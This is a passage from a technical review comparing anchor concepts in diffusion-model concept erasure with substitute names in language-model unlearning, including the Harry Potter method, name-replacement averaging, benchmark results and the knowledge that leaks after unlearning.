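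Sibling anchors also raise a problem for people that doesn't arise for trucks, because the sibling is another real person. The actress Lupita Nyong'o appears more than a dozen times in the list of anchors for the 100 erased celebrities. If the redirection works as intended, prompts for more than a dozen people will produce pictures that resemble her. Using "a person" as the anchor removes a likeness without substituting someone else's.

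For nudity, a more specific anchor worked better than a general one but reduced image quality more. With SPEED, the anchor "a person wearing clothes" left 75 detections of exposed body parts in a standard set of test pictures, while anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" left 15. But FID on everyday captions worsened from 25.8 to 31.6 with SPEED and from 9.2 to 14.3 with MACE.

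Other work has found similar requirements for anchors. *AutoAnchor* (2026) notes that "naked" fails as an anchor for "nude" because the two mean nearly the same thing, while "Mickey Mouse" is too unrelated to give training a useful direction. Its method groups and combines candidate concepts, then adjusts the result to bring it closer to the erased concept. *AdvAnchor* (2025) slightly changes the embedding of the erased concept itself, so that the anchor stays nearby but no longer produces the same pictures.

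### Why the 2023 test found no difference

These results seem to contradict Kumari and colleagues' claim that concept ablation is robust to the choice of anchor. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different anchors. For Grumpy Cat, the 2023 study used a sibling concept and two general classes. A synonym would probably have failed to erase her, and an unrelated concept would probably have done more damage to images of other cats.

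Grumpy Cat is also an easy case because she is a single animal with an unusual face, so almost any picture of another cat counts as a success. Garbage trucks are harder to remove, because a model that learns to draw trucks in general may still draw garbage trucks. The later studies also measured how each anchor affected related concepts. The 2023 result therefore supports only the claim that several sensible anchors can remove a narrow, distinctive concept.

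The editing method also matters. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) edits a model by rotating its weights, which is meant to preserve the relations among them, and finds only small differences between anchors. Across five everyday classes such as airplanes and deer, a classifier still recognised the erased concept in 7.4% of pictures with an empty anchor, 6.2% with a random one and 4.6% with the paper's own choice. Recognition of other concepts was about 98% with all three anchors. These classes are much less alike than two breeds of spaniel, so the test could easily have missed damage to sibling concepts.

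In the same paper's test on 100 celebrities, with "car" as the anchor, the erased celebrities were recognisable in 4.5% of pictures and the other celebrities in 94.7%. With an empty prompt, the figures were 4.3% and 91.6%. An anchor unrelated to people worked well, which suggests that a careful editing method can make up for a distant anchor.

*TEA* (2026) reduces the dependence in another way. It uses anchors as examples of acceptable prompts that mark one side of a boundary, and never trains the model to imitate them. Its original anchors for nudity mentioned dresses, robes or swimwear. Erasure still worked when the researchers deleted the word "naked" from the prompts without replacing it. But deletion doesn't always produce a safe prompt. For example, "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

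### Generic anchors with a limit on the change

Some papers still use generic anchors despite the case for siblings, including *Differential Vector Erasure*. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) also rely on user-supplied anchors, such as "person" for Barack Obama and "robot" for R2D2. They argue that no replacement is objectively right, since "person", "African American" or "US president" could each replace "Barack Obama".

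Their method doesn't require the erased concept to become the anchor. It changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention with two main losses:

push = max( sim(W p_e, W₀ p_e) − m_push, 0 )

pull = max( m_pull − sim(W p_e, W₀ p_g) / sim(W₀ p_e, W₀ p_g), 0 )

Here p_e and p_g are the embeddings of the erased concept and the generic anchor, and W₀ and W are a matrix before and after editing. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The push loss moves the erased concept away from its old representation until the similarity between them falls to m_push. The pull loss applies only if the concept's similarity to the anchor falls below a fraction m_pull of its original value. With m_pull set to 0.40, a name that starts with a similarity of 0.50 to "person" can fall to 0.20 before the pull loss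 applies. Two further losses keep the anchor's own representation and the model's response to an empty prompt stable.

Using a ratio makes sense because the same anchor can be close to one concept and far from another. Across 50 celebrities, similarity to "person" averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Random object words averaged 0.37, so for some celebrities "person" may be hardly closer than a random object word. This could also help explain why general classes did poorly in Bui and colleagues' test, since a breed's name may be closer to another breed's than to "dog".

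Chatthee and colleagues tested preservation on 50 celebrities and 50 artists' styles that they had not used in training. For celebrities, styles, and characters and products such as Mickey Mouse and the MacBook, their method gave a better trade-off between erasure and preservation than the seven methods they compared it with, including concept ablation. For nudity, it roughly matched the best of them. When they erased three concepts from FLUX, a newer image generator, detection of those concepts fell to 1%, compared with 33% for UCE. ESD reached zero but changed the pictures of other concepts about six times as much. The experiments didn't include sibling anchors, so they show that limiting the change makes a generic anchor less harmful, but not that a generic anchor is better than a sibling.

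### Naming what to keep

Researchers can also protect related concepts directly. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) does this with a small bank of concepts to keep. The paper calls these concepts anchors too, although the model never draws them in place of the erased one. Its method, CARE, edits the cross-attention values during image generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

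It builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which records the value vector t that a name such as "Snoopy" produces and subtracts that direction from the values in the user's prompt. The trouble is that t also contains features that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters. CARE replaces t with a corrected direction:

d = ( (1/M) BᵀB + γI )⁻¹ t

B holds the value vectors of the M concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose value vectors have only two components, one for a general cartoon look and one for features unique to Snoopy, and t is (1, 1). If the other characters use only the first component, with an average square of 1, and γ is 0.2, the formula divides the first component by 1.2 and the second by 0.2. This gives (0.83, 5), so the edit mainly removes what is unique to Snoopy. With a very large γ, the formula divides both components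 by almost the same number, so the direction is almost the same as AdaVD's.

The table shows what happened after each method erased Snoopy. FID measures how much the pictures of other concepts changed.

| Method | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse | FID for Pikachu | FID for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| Concept ablation | 25.4 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
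| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

CARE did best in every column, but AdaVD had most of the same advantage over concept ablation. CARE's bank of concepts adds a smaller improvement, and it can weaken erasure when several concepts are erased together. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

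Choosing concepts for the bank raises the same problem of distance. In a smaller test that erased Bruce Lee, a bank that avoided closely related concepts gave a CLIP score of 17.2 for him and an FID of 6.5 for Tom Cruise. A bank of closely related concepts gave 22.9 and 10.0, both worse. The researchers' explanation is that the method then protects some of Bruce Lee's own features.

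## Which substitute works best in language models

Researchers have rarely tested substitutes in language models the way they have tested anchors in image generators, by erasing the same concept many times and changing only the anchor. Liu and colleagues come closest, varying how many replacement names the teacher distribution draws on. Averaging over many names makes the model more likely to say it has no information about the erased person, while using a single name makes it more likely to invent biographical details. A few later studies vary the kind of substitute instead, and their results conflict on whether a famous name works better than an obscure one.

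### Name replacement as a causal intervention

Liu and colleagues set a narrower task than Eldan and Russinovich did. Given a person and a document about them, such as a Wikipedia page, the model should forget what the document says about that person and keep everything else in it. To justify replacing names, they use causal inference, which separates the effect of one variable on another from correlations that a common cause produces. Their causal graph has three variables:

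- X is the input, such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of".
- Y is the output, such as "Rantzau".
- E is the set of facts about Wattenbach, the German historian.

Arrows run from E to X, from E to Y and from X to Y. E is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y. The facts of Wattenbach's life explain both why the text mentions 1819 and why "Rantzau" comes next. The arrow from X to Y represents what the text implies without those facts, such as that a town's name should follow. Unlearning should keep this arrow and remove the influence of E.

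In the real world, E has one value, e₀ = (1819, Rantzau). The researchers imagine other worlds in which Wattenbach was a different person, such as one with e₁ = (1923, New York). A standard result called the backdoor formula then gives the output distribution without the confounder:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

Here "do" means setting the input to x instead of observing it. The formula averages the next-word predictions across possible worlds, weighting each world by its probability before anyone reads the text. Ordinary prediction would weight each world by p(E = e | X = x), so a text that mentions Wattenbach and 1819 would count as evidence for the world in which he was born in Rantzau.

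A language model can only predict text for the real world, because it learned from real facts. For the imaginary worlds, Liu and colleagues use other people's biographies. In one such world, Wattenbach has Alan Turing's biography, and the model can already continue a text about Turing. Each replacement name provides one possible value of E, and all names get equal weight. Name replacement in the Harry Potter method is the special case with a single name.

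The derivation assumes that facts about everything else stay fixed when E changes, and that the input influences the output, not the reverse. The second assumption fails for "Germany is the birth country of", where the answer, "Wattenbach", probably determined how the sentence began. Such sentences are rare on Wikipedia, where most sentences start with the person's name. For other documents, the researchers suggest first rewriting the text in Wikipedia's style.

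Names are also hard to replace because they carry information themselves. A model that had no information about Wilhelm Wattenbach could still infer from his name that he was German, and this inference belongs to the arrow from X to Y. Replacing his name with "Jorge Delgado" removes it. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem for books by using titles with similar meanings, such as "Slate Tales" for "Shale Stories", so that the model can still infer the subject, but for people they use a single list of random names.

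### Three steps for each name

To build the teacher distribution, a program repeats three steps for every replacement name:

1. It changes the name in the document, so the original model reads "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".
2. It adds an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston. The altered text still contains facts about Wattenbach, and the instruction steers the model toward what it would say about Marston.
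3. It changes the name back. Wherever the document mentions Wattenbach, the program moves the probability of "Marston" to "Wattenbach", so the teacher doesn't switch to another person.

The program then averages the distributions and trains the new model to match the average at every token of the original document. Training takes less than ten minutes on two GPUs.

Liu and colleagues also tested the last two steps by removing each in turn while erasing two people at a time. Without the instruction, the model fabricated more and was easier to trick into revealing facts. Removing the third step sharply reduced the quality of its answers, as in the Dany Robin example. The original Harry Potter method has neither step, only the corrections for repeated names described earlier.

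### Averaging over many names

Suppose that for each replacement name the original model gives 0.90 to a different birthplace and 0.10 to "unknown". The numbers are invented.

| Names averaged | Probability of each birthplace | Probability of "unknown" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A birthplace |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | A birthplace |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tie |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.10 | "Unknown" |

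"Unknown" never becomes more likely in this example, and an answer picked at random from this distribution would still be a town 90% of the time. Averaging therefore can't fully explain why the model nearly always replies that it doesn't know. The training documents are Wikipedia pages, which contain no such replies, and Liu and colleagues report that the behaviour carries over to questions by itself. A plausible reason is that chat models have already learned to reply that they don't know when no answer stands out.

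The example also assumes that no two names lead to the same answer. Six of the 20 names on the published list look German, including Rudolf Engel and Heinrich Pfeiffer. If the question asks for a country of birth and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.90 for each of these six names, the average for "Germany" is 6 × 0.90 / 20 = 0.27, well ahead of "unknown". The model would then answer "Germany" for every erased person, including the French actress Dany Robin, and would be correct about Wattenbach. Using names from many countries would make this less likely.

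To measure the effect of averaging, the researchers erased five pairs of people, each with six sets of names, for 30 runs at each number of names. With more names, both the teacher and the trained model fabricated less. Overall performance improved and fewer runs failed badly, so the choice of any particular name mattered less.

### Results on 100 real people

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning) from 100 real people. They left out celebrities, because facts about a celebrity connect to so much else that removing them would damage the model. Each person's page had fewer than 2,000 views a month, and Llama 2 7B could answer at least four questions about them. GPT-4 wrote three sets of questions:

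| Subject | Number of questions | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The erased people | 476 | The model admits that it doesn't know |
| Entities whose pages are linked to the erased person's page, such as towns | 1,826 | The model answers correctly |
| Other, popular people | 493 | The model answers correctly |

The researchers report that with 20 substitute names, the model answered over 90% of the questions about erased people by indicating that the information was unavailable. When they asked about the professions of the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi, it replied that it couldn't find anyone called that. With only one substitute name, it called him a Swiss-Italian physician.

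An appendix gives more detailed scores but omits the number of people the model had to forget. GPT-4 rated how well the answers protected the facts and how fluent and relevant they were, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Protection of facts | Quality of answers | Answers counted as "unavailable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 69% |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 32% |
| Instruction to act as if ignorant | 0.88 | 0.85 | 88% |
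| Original name replacement, rebuilt | 0.75 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Improved method, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Improved method, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 84% |

The last figure is 84%, not over 90%. The two figures may describe the same result, because the paper's main chart scales each score so that the best method gets 100, and 84 is 95% of the table's highest rate, 88. The count isn't reliable by itself, since gradient ascent gets 69% in the table while producing almost nothing readable.

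In this table, using 20 names instead of one improves answer quality much more than it raises the rate of admitted ignorance. Liu and colleagues say that averaging reduces fabrication most when the model has to forget only two people.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) retested name replacement on ten of the same people, with very different results. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer only 9% of the questions about erased people, and Qwen 2.5 7B declined 12%. This version has the original model write passages about unrelated people, then puts the erased person's name into them. The paper doesn't describe averaging the predictions for several names at the same position, so the retest is weak evidence about the version with 20 names. But it suggests that replacing names is not enough to make a model decline to answer.

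Sun and colleagues also give a reason to expect more names to help. They argue that if a model saw enough conflicting replacements, it could remove the original fact more easily than it could memorise all the alternatives. They consider this impractical for open questions, which have too many possible answers.

### One name comes closer to a retrained model

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, one name did better than 20 by the usual definition of perfect unlearning. Researchers can afford to retrain a model without the erased authors here, because the model learns about them only in a short final stage of training. They compare the two models using a ratio for each question:

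R = average probability of altered, wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The formula adjusts each probability for the length of the answer. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models could come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably tell the two sets of ratios apart.

A model that has never read about an author still guesses, sometimes confidently. In an invented example, it might give a probability of 0.40 to the wrong answers and 0.10 to the right one on one question, for a ratio of 4, and happen to favor the right answer on another, for a ratio of 0.2. Averaging over 20 names makes all the answers about equally likely, so most ratios end up near 1. Liu and colleagues found this pattern, and the retrained model and the version with one name had more extreme ratios.

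With 10% of the authors erased, both versions matched the retrained model better than any alternative, and the version with one name came closest. Most of the other methods scored below 0.05. With 5% erased, NPO matched the retrained model better but lost more general ability, even though it was trained using data about the remaining authors.

The best number of names therefore depends on the goal. A company that has to show its model behaves as if it had never seen someone's data would prefer one name. A company that wants to keep its model from inventing facts about that person would prefer 20, even though this makes the model more cautious than one that never saw the data.

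### Famous names, obscure names and "I don't know"

Liu and colleagues observed that substituting lesser-known names removed more knowledge, but they give no figures. They had GPT-4 make up names such as Amy Blackwood. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to the model's internal representations, making that of the erased entity resemble those of unknown entities.

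Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found the opposite. They don't train the model on text. They edit one layer so that the name of the erased person activates the representation of someone else. Let h_f be the layer's representation of Stephen King, h_t its representation of Donald Trump, and v_f what one part of the layer normally adds when it reads King's name. The edit changes this addition to

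v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f)

The rest of the layer still contributes h_f − v_f, so the total is now h_t. Later layers therefore process King's name as if it were Trump's. The edit takes 21 seconds and barely changes the layer's output for other inputs.

The researchers tried four people as substitutes (Donald Trump, Apple's Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and the obscure Augustin Chaho), as well as the game Minecraft and avocados. All the substitutes worked, and the differences between them were small. Among the people, the more popular the substitute, the less the model retained about the erased person, with hardly any exceptions. Minecraft and avocados did slightly worse than the people, although Minecraft still worked well. In image generators, by contrast, unrelated anchors suppressed the erased concept most.

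The two groups probably disagree about whether a substitute should be famous because they measure success differently. Ye and colleagues measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls. Their edited model answers that King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal*, Trump's business book, which counts as a complete success by this measure. A famous substitute supplies many facts to replace the old ones. Liu and colleagues also want the model to say that it doesn't know, and a made-up name helps because the model has few facts to give about it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also favors stated uncertainty, arguing that fabricated substitutes mislead users more.

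Ye and colleagues also redirected names to random noise and to a representation that triggers a refusal. Redirecting to noise erased slightly less than redirecting to a real person. Redirecting to a refusal sometimes erased more, especially on plain questions, but its results varied more between types of question.

Some differences between substitutes disappear when the method also removes the old content directly. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, edit a layer so that a sensitive input leads to a neutral output, such as the marker that ends a text. Their edit minimises three terms:

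‖M_fᵀ(W̃K_f)‖² + ‖W̃K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W̃K₀ − M₀‖²

K_f represents the sensitive inputs, M_f their old outputs and M_n the neutral output. K₀ and M₀ are the inputs and outputs of general knowledge to keep, and W̃ is the edited weight matrix. The first term makes the new outputs perpendicular to the old ones, the second moves them toward the substitute, and the third protects other knowledge. In practice, the method enforces the first term exactly by removing the old direction from everything the layer produces. If the old output points along the first of two axes, the substitutes (1, 2) and (−2, 2) both become (0, 2) and have the same effect.

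The form of the answer matters in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares three ways of teaching such a model to say "I don't know". Training on reasoning that plausibly ends in uncertainty got the best average score for forgetting and usefulness, 0.60, compared with 0.56 for a method called Answer IDK and 0.48 for putting a flat refusal in the reasoning. This probably works best because coherent reasoning toward uncertainty leaves the model fewer ways to work out the erased fact.

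### Linked facts after name replacement

The WPU questions on linked entities measure the kind of damage to encyclopedia knowledge that Eldan and Russinovich warned about but never measured. Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps general ability high without training on any retain data, though it still loses some. One of their sample answers is about Montevarchi, an Italian town that grew partly because of wool and silk. The model's answer still attributed the growth to wool and silk after Varchi was erased using 20 substitute names, but attributed it to wine when only one was used.

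Sun and colleagues give figures for their own version of name replacement. The last row shows a method they propose instead, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about the erased person.

| Score on linked entities, Llama 3.1 8B | Open questions | Yes-or-no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6 | 45.0 | 76.7 |
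| Name replacement | 55.7 | 24.3 | 73.1 |
| Even spread over options | 60.5 | 37.3 | 63.2 |

Name replacement lowered the score by about four points on both open and multiple-choice questions. The larger drop on yes-or-no questions is harder to interpret because the original model already scored below chance. The alternative did not lower the score on open questions, but it lowered the score by more than 13 points on multiple choice, the format used in its training. Which method appears to protect linked facts better therefore depends on the type of question.

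One wrong answer shows how the damage can happen. When asked where Rantzau is, the model with name replacement put it in New York State. Sun and colleagues trace this to a training passage that replaced Germany with the United States. The model had learned a false fact about Wattenbach's life and extended it to the village.

This is a risk of replacing one person with another whose biography involves different places. Averaging over names from many countries should weaken any single false link, but the retest didn't include that version.

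### Linked facts under other losses

Most of the evidence on damaged neighbours in language models comes from methods that don't replace names. Some of these methods train the model to refuse. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, erased 100 well-known people from Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and tested facts closely related to each. Their own method edits the weights so that many prompts about a person lead to an "unknown" answer.

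| Method | Erased person: questions | Erased person: fill in the blank | Neighbours: questions | Neighbours: fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 84.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| Training to refuse | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 | 86.9 |
| Han and colleagues' edit | 7.4 | 18.2 | 64.5 | 79.8 |

Refusal training nearly halved the score on questions about neighbours, but lowered it by only about nine points when the model had to fill in a missing word that tested the same kind of knowledge. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions in general instead of forgetting one person. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern with 200 people. For knowledge the model should keep, refusal training cut the probability of correct answers to questions by 48%, but by only 5% for multiple choice. Liu and colleagues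 also found that models they had trained to refuse rejected many ordinary questions, even though the training included examples of questions to answer.

Refusals may spread so easily because a refusal is the same whoever the question is about. With name replacement, the teacher's output for a linked entity stays close to the original model's, so there is less change to spread. The four-point loss in the retest is much smaller than the loss from refusal training, but the two tests used different people and questions.

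Unlearning can do the most damage to examples near the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows this in two simplified cases, gradient ascent in linear regression and training on random labels in logistic regression. The second is closer to name replacement, because random labels are a crude kind of substitute. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in a language model, where answers changed more for retained examples whose internal representations were closer to those of the erased material. The paper's remedy is to train on nearby examples more often during unlearning.

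Nearness in this sense isn't always nearness in subject, because two sentences can share a form while their subjects have little to do with each other. *RippleBench* (2025) instead measures how damage changes with semantic distance, which can be estimated, for example, by how highly a search system ranks one Wikipedia topic when given another.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, lowered the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". They estimate that this weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it weakens the sentence about France. The figure compares the weight changes for the two sentences and isn't a drop in the model's accuracy about Spain. Each weight change is the product of the activations entering a layer and the error signal passed back to it, and both are similar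 for any sentence about a capital. Training can therefore make "Paris" less likely by erasing the meaning of "capital" from the model.

That experiment used no substitute, since the loss only lowered the probability of the right answer. A substitute would change the error signal but not the activity entering the layer, so training the model to output "Lyon" would probably still disturb the answer "Madrid" somewhat.

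Sondej and Yang reduce the overlap by filtering out what many sentences have in common before computing the weight change. They remove the 24 strongest shared directions from the activity and the 36 strongest from the error signal. Upman and colleagues' correction for image generators works on the same principle. The filter works with any loss, so researchers could also add it to name replacement.

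## What still gets through after substitution

Filters and better substitutes control what a model learns from its training inputs, but they can't guarantee that it will use the substitute for other prompts. Concept ablation trains on captions that contain the name "Van Gogh", and the Harry Potter method trains mostly on passages from the novels. An image generator may still connect a painting with its title, and a language model may still connect a spell with a quiz question, because training never corrected their responses to those prompts. This explains many of the leaks researchers have found in both kinds of model. Some leaks may also occur because the substitute is too similar to the original.

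### Titles and misspellings in image generators

Kumari and colleagues tested the removal of Van Gogh's style with ten prompts that all named him, including one for the "starry night" painting in the style of Van Gogh. The style disappeared when the prompt included his name, but a request for a "starry night painting" without it still produced the famous picture. The researchers could fix this by erasing the title as a separate concept, but someone has to notice the problem first, and a famous painter has many well-known titles. Several of their test prompts for Salvador Dalí also pair a title, such as *The Persistence of Memory*, with his name, so they don't test whether the title alone would still produce the painting.

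Nobody knows how common such leaks are. Garg and Tiwari repeated the experiment and found two other Van Gogh titles that no longer produced his style.

Misspellings are a milder version of the same problem. They brought erased characters back only when Kumari and colleagues had changed just the text embedding, probably because an embedding belongs to one token, while the cross-attention matrices process every word in the prompt. If the text encoder represents a misspelled name much like the correct one, a change to those matrices affects both. A painting's title can have a very different representation from the painter's name, so the change may not reach it. (Synonym anchors leak for another reason, which is that they hardly change the model at all.)

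### The leaks in the original Harry Potter paper

Eldan and Russinovich found no trace of the books in the vast majority of their model's answers, but they published two exceptions. When they asked for famous fictional schools, its output included "Hogwarts School for Magic", attributed to a "Harry Hex" series. When they asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it produced "Mudblood", as the original model had.

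The form of the question might explain the first leak, "Hogwarts". A request for a list of schools looks nothing like a passage from a novel, and it doesn't mention Harry Potter. A gap in the dictionary can't explain this leak, because "Hogwarts" was an anchor term with its own generic translation. For "Mudblood", GPT-4 may simply have left the word out of the dictionary. The paper prints 11 of the roughly 1,500 entries, and "Mudblood" isn't one of them.

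### Three early tests by outsiders

The researchers released their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. Three groups did so within about five months. Their results are now dated because they concern a single 2023 model based on Llama 2 7B, but the groups tested the full method, which many later benchmarks don't.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) estimates whether a model has trained on a text from the text's least likely words, because a model usually gives some words very low probability if the text is new to it. The paper uses this score to find places where unlearning might have failed, by looking for text that the original and unlearned models scored within about 15% of each other.

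For their first test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, of which 103 met the criterion. The unlearned model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers measured what share of the words in GPT-4's reference answer appeared in its answers. The average was 0.23 for the selected questions and 0.10 for the rest. The model correctly answered that Hedwig is a white owl, that Hagrid's giant spider is called Aragog and that "Accio" summons objects. Some of the published successes are weaker evidence. For example, the model could have guessed from fairy tales that the magical creature that guards treasure is a dragon.

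For the second test, Shi and colleagues divided the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words, of which 188 met the criterion. The model wrote 20 continuations of each of these from its first 200 words, and GPT-4 rated how closely they matched the real story from 1 to 5. The researchers report that 5.3% of the continuations scored at least 4, and also that ten passages did. Ten out of 188 is 5.3%, so these are probably the same result. Ten is about 1% of all the passages, but the other 800 or so weren't tested. The test also didn't include a model that hadn't been trained on the books, so some of the similarity may come from good guesses based on those 200 words.

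Lynch and colleagues tested the models on 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4, in two formats. In the two-choice format, the model chose between the right answer and a wrong one, which was either obviously wrong or a plausible detail from the books. In the short-answer format, the model wrote a sentence and GPT-4 graded it. The gap between the unlearned and original models was much smaller on two-choice questions than on the familiarity score. On short answers, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

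The researchers suggest that the two-choice gap is small partly because the model can answer "A" without writing any of the words it had learned to avoid. The scoring also narrows the gap, because a model that knows nothing would still get about half the questions right. Neither point explains the short answers, which require the model to write names such as "Hedwig". A more likely reason is that quiz questions look very different from the novels, so training on the novels had little effect on how the model answers them.

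Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, asked the model ten questions, some of them repeats. Two answers named Harry Potter and two others came close. The model correctly defined "muggle" as a person without magic, but credited the Harry Potter books to Terry Pratchett. When asked nearly the same question again, it mentioned a "Harry Harris" series by Jasper Fforde. It also identified the villain "he who shall not be named" as Voldemar Grunther and placed him in a video game. When asked for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs, it wrote about a boy called Timmy who did not resemble Harry. The test is too small to estimate how often the model recalls the series, but it is enough to disprove the original paper's claim to have "effectively" erased its ability to do so.

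In the leaked answers, the model attributes its facts to a Harry Hex, a Harry Harris, a Harry Roper or a Harry Rex. The training could produce this pattern because, when the input contains "Harry", the label for the next word comes from a text about Jon and is rarely "Potter". The model may have learned to avoid "Potter" after "Harry" while keeping much of what it knew about the books. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has tested it.

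### Paraphrases and questions that need an extra step

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench, a benchmark that tests whether forgetting extends beyond the exact questions used in training. It covers 13 existing methods, some of them variants of one another. For the Harry Potter test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 200 questions and answers about the books, then made it forget 50 of them. GPT-4 reworded the questions. The scores below measure how much of the right answer the model still gave, from 0 to 100.

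| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model never trained on the 50 questions | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| NPO | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Subtracting the reinforced model | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 70.2 | 67.2 |

UGBench labels the subtraction method "Who's Harry Potter", but, like the version in *MUSE*, the method doesn't use generic translations. UGBench also sets α to 1 instead of 5. The result therefore provides little evidence about substitution.

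Every method in this table scored slightly lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, so the main problem is that the models had barely forgotten anything. The table therefore only weakly supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods forget only the exact wording. In another of their tests, on one of TOFU's subsets of invented authors, rewording made a small difference. After subtraction, the model gave a paraphrase of the right answer an average probability of 11.5% for the original questions and 12.6% for the reworded ones.

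Questions that require an extra step of reasoning reveal more. A model made to forget who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to say when that son's birthday is. On a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, the eight methods compared scored between 56 and 63 on the erased facts, but between 72 and 76 on questions that used those facts as a step. The results don't include a model that had never learned the facts, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in how hard the questions are.

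Later work has found that models can still leak information about an erased person when a prompt doesn't use the person's usual name. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B with nicknames and descriptions, and reports that after unlearning with several recent methods, the model still performs close to the original on these prompts. The problem is therefore not specific to methods that use a substitute.

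Unfamiliar prompts may not explain everything that still gets through. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) applied the Harry Potter method to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They tested the models' knowledge of the novels and, in separate tests, of US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network linking people, places and things that are mentioned together, then scored each prompt by how well connected the names in it were.

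Before unlearning, the models recalled more when the entities named in a prompt were better connected, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the Harry Potter method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, the correlations became negative. The researchers interpret this to mean that the Harry Potter method suppresses the model's answers but leaves the underlying connections intact. They also rewrote prompts to name more of the connected entities without changing the question, which raised the rate of correct recall after the Harry Potter method from 0.11 to 0.69.

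Shah and colleagues found that prompts full of names from the books leaked the most. The novels are full of those names too, which suggests that leaks don't come only from prompts unlike the training text. The extra names may give a model more clues for working out an answer from the information it retains.

### When the erased name is the answer

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) argues that forgetting a person involves two tasks. The model should not give the person's details when a prompt contains the name, and it should not give the name when a prompt contains the details. In the paper's example, a user can ask what Harry Potter did to Voldemort or who defeated Voldemort. Both questions concern the same fact, but the erased name is the answer to the second.

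A language model that no longer completes a fact about a name may still produce the name from a description. The model learns to predict what comes next, so unlearning "Harry Potter defeated Voldemort" can make "Voldemort" less likely after "Harry Potter" without making "Harry Potter" less likely after a description of Voldemort's defeat.

Yamashita and colleagues measured the difference by using gradient ascent to erase knowledge of 30 real people, one at a time. They tested only facts that the original model knew, so it scored 100% by definition. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

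| Training text | Erased name still given | Erased person's details still given | Other people's names still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts, lowering only the details after the name | 80.1% | 23.9% | 83.5% |
| Full sentences about the person | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 69.8% |

After training on short facts alone, the model lost most of the details but could still name the person four times out of five. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller gap, at 55.3% for names and 37.6% for details. Training on full sentences removed the names as well, probably because it lowers the probability of every word, including the name. But training on full sentences alone also made the model forget most other people's names.

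These experiments didn't use substitutes, so the figures don't apply directly to the Harry Potter method. In the novels, names appear both before and after the details associated with them, which should help. One of Eldan and Russinovich's prompts describes Harry climbing the headmaster's tower to speak to "Professor", and the next word in the original is "Dumbledore". The first token of that name had a probability of 72% before unlearning and about zero after 40 steps. Unlearning can therefore suppress a name, at least when the prompt reads like a passage from the novels.

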